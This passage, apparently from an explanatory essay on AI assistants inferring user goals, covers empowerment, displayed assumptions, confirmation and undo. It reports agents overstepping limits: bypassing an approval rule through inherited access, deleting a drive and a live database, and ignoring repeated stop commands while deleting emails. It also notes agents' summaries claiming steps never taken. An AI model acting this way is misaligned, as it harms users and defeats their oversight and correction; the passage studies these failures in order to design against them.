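The woman with the single sheet would have been harder to help. In the standard game, the machine knows everything the person knows except her objective, so the game can't represent the woman's false belief about how to load the pages. A designer could add such beliefs to the hidden information, but would again have to think of them first.

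The standard game also assumes that the person's objective doesn't change. A machine can infer that objective only if it has a roughly correct model of how her wants lead to her actions.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Another approach is to increase what the person is able to do, whatever her goal is. Researchers measure this with a quantity called empowerment:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; resulting state)

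I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much a person's actions reveal about the state that results. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. Suppose a woman in a corridor with four doors has time to go through one. If three are locked, she can end up in the corridor or in one room, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If all four are unlocked, she has five possible outcomes and about 2.3 bits. An assistant can therefore empower her by unlocking the doors, without inferring which room she wants.

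Du and colleagues applied this to assistance in 2020, estimating a person's empowerment by simulating random actions. Most early tests used simple grids and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Programmers often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Asking about the assumption would interrupt them, so Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to end its suggestion before it had to assume anything.

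Their method assumes that someone writing predictable code isn't making much of a choice. The researchers take a program that a person wrote, cut it off at a random point, and have a language model calculate the probability of each remaining piece in turn. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3. The running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.77 and then 0.23. If the threshold is 0.5, they train the assistant to suggest the first three pieces and stop. The fourth is hard to predict, so it is probably a decision for the programmer.

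In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative (p = 0.015). They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions, so some people may have liked being interrupted less. In a separate test on difficult programming problems, a language model played the programmer. Its success rate with this assistant was, on average, nearly triple its rate with an ordinarily trained one.

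Ellis and colleagues say their approach doesn't try to infer the person's goal, and it's true that the assistant has no list of goals. But it still relies on a prior, because the language model predicts code based on what programmers usually write. When someone wants something unusual, the predictable continuation is wrong, just as normal margins are wrong for a user who wanted custom ones. The damage is smaller here because the suggestions are short and the programmer can reject them.

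Giving users more options may not always be the right aim. Zhao and colleagues argue that the right higher-level aim depends on the user, and give empowerment as an example of one that designers choose in advance. A student learning to program may need to write the predictable parts herself. Someone organising a birthday party may just want an assistant to order a cake, even though this leaves her with fewer choices.

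Increasing one person's options can reduce someone else's. In one incident Wang and colleagues describe, an agent exploring a gym's booking system for its user removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. A measure of only the user's options would miss this harm.

A copier designed to empower its users might have helped the woman with the single sheet without inferring anything about her goal. If it had offered the Start button whenever there was paper in the handler, she could have copied her document one page at a time, though she would have had to sort the pages by hand.

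It would have done much less for the people who mistook the document handler for the cover, because they already had every option they needed but didn't know which part to move. Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways of choosing actions, so it has the same value whether or not a person knows what their options are. Using it as a goal means assuming that people can find and use what is available to them, which is often what they need help with.

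### Showing the user what the system has assumed

Because the system will sometimes be wrong, designers can also make its mistakes easier to notice. The simplest way is to have it display the goal it has inferred. If Operator had displayed "I'm going to buy these eggs for $31" and waited, the journalist could have said no.

The wording of a displayed assumption matters, though. Bluebonnet displayed its assumption to the woman with the single sheet, but she could easily take "the document" to mean the page she had just put in the handler. A message that all the pages should now be in the handler would have been harder to misread.

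An agent also needs to report what it did. In the margins example, a display of the inferred goal might correctly have shown custom margins while the document had normal ones. The report should be based on the document or the log, since agents' own summaries sometimes include steps they planned but never took.

The blind participants in Kodandaram and colleagues' study wanted an agent to explain its plan, ask for missing information and confirm its assumptions, especially before doing something hard to undo. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Some also wanted it to explain what was on the screen and leave the task to them. An agent that does these things can help before it has inferred the whole goal, and the user can notice a misunderstanding before anything has changed.

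Wang and colleagues point out that confirmation doesn't always work. An agent may skip the step, or the designer may have left it out for the one operation that mattered. An agent may also inherit someone's authority to approve. Amazon's coding agent Kiro had an engineer's access rights, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve certain changes. It then took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. People who approve one harmless action after another may also stop reading what they approve, which is a reason to save confirmation for steps that are hard to reverse.

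### Keeping track of what has happened

A record of earlier steps can reveal misunderstandings that the current state does not show. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (Frederiksen, 2026) reports a test of a system that is in some ways a modern Bluebonnet. An animated robot face talked people through repairing a box with ten loose wires. Users had to tell it whether a sticker was blue or green, connect four wires according to the colour, and confirm that a lamp had come on.

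Like Bluebonnet, the system started with a plan, but it also recorded the whole conversation and whether each step was pending, active, completed or skipped. One part of the program chose the current step, and another part talked to the user but couldn't move to a different step by itself. Users could therefore ask questions or chat without the program losing its place. The system relied on users to report what they saw and did, which gave it some of the information that Bluebonnet's sensors missed.

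Nineteen of the 20 participants finished the repair. They took an average of about 20 conversational turns, when 9 would have been enough, partly because they asked for clarification. Frederiksen compared this with an online version of the task but not with a printed manual, so we can't tell from the study how much the conversation helped. The task also had an unusually clear test of success, because the lamp came on only when the right four wires were connected. Without such a test, a system that relies on users' reports will repeat their mistakes. For example, the woman with the single sheet would probably have told the copier, sincerely, that her document was loaded.

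### Undoing and correcting mistakes

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a wrong guess, so a system can reasonably act on weaker evidence. In the calendar example, a wrong entry was a loss of 4 and a right one a gain of 1, so the threshold for acting without asking was 0.8. If an undo button cuts the loss from a wrong entry to 0.25, the threshold falls to 0.2. But the button helps only if the user notices the mistake. If she misses half of the wrong entries, the average loss is about 2.1 and the threshold rises to 0.68. An undo button is therefore much more useful when the system also makes clear what it has done.

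Wang and colleagues stress that a designer can't always add reversibility afterwards. Google's coding agent Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, so there was nothing to restore from. A safer design would let an agent move files to the bin but not delete them permanently, even if the user sometimes had a little tidying to do.

The user also needs to be able to stop the agent. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting the emails in her inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she got to her computer and shut it down. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. Another agent, made by Replit, deleted a live database although the user had told it not to change anything.

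Both users had been clear, so they probably didn't need a system that was better at inferring intent. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is just another instruction for the model to weigh against the others. Withholding a permission from the agent, or cutting off its access with a stop button, doesn't depend on how the model interprets the user's words.

For less urgent corrections, words and actions work well together. Breaking a block in Minecraft is quick and shows exactly where the mistake is. But an action can be ambiguous. When people pushed a robot's arm to straighten a cup, the program interpreted the push as a correction to the cup's height. A few words would have made clear that they were correcting its angle.

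A copier with all of these features would have had a good chance of catching most of the failures Suchman recorded. Its record of recent events would have exposed the confusion between the handler and the cover. If it could also process speech, it could have caught the misunderstanding about the single sheet before page two went in.

However, this approach assumes that users can recognise a mistake, and beginners sometimes can't. The pair who raised a false alarm over their first master page might have told the copier that it had made too few copies. If the copier had treated this as a correction and started again, it would have cancelled a job that was going well.
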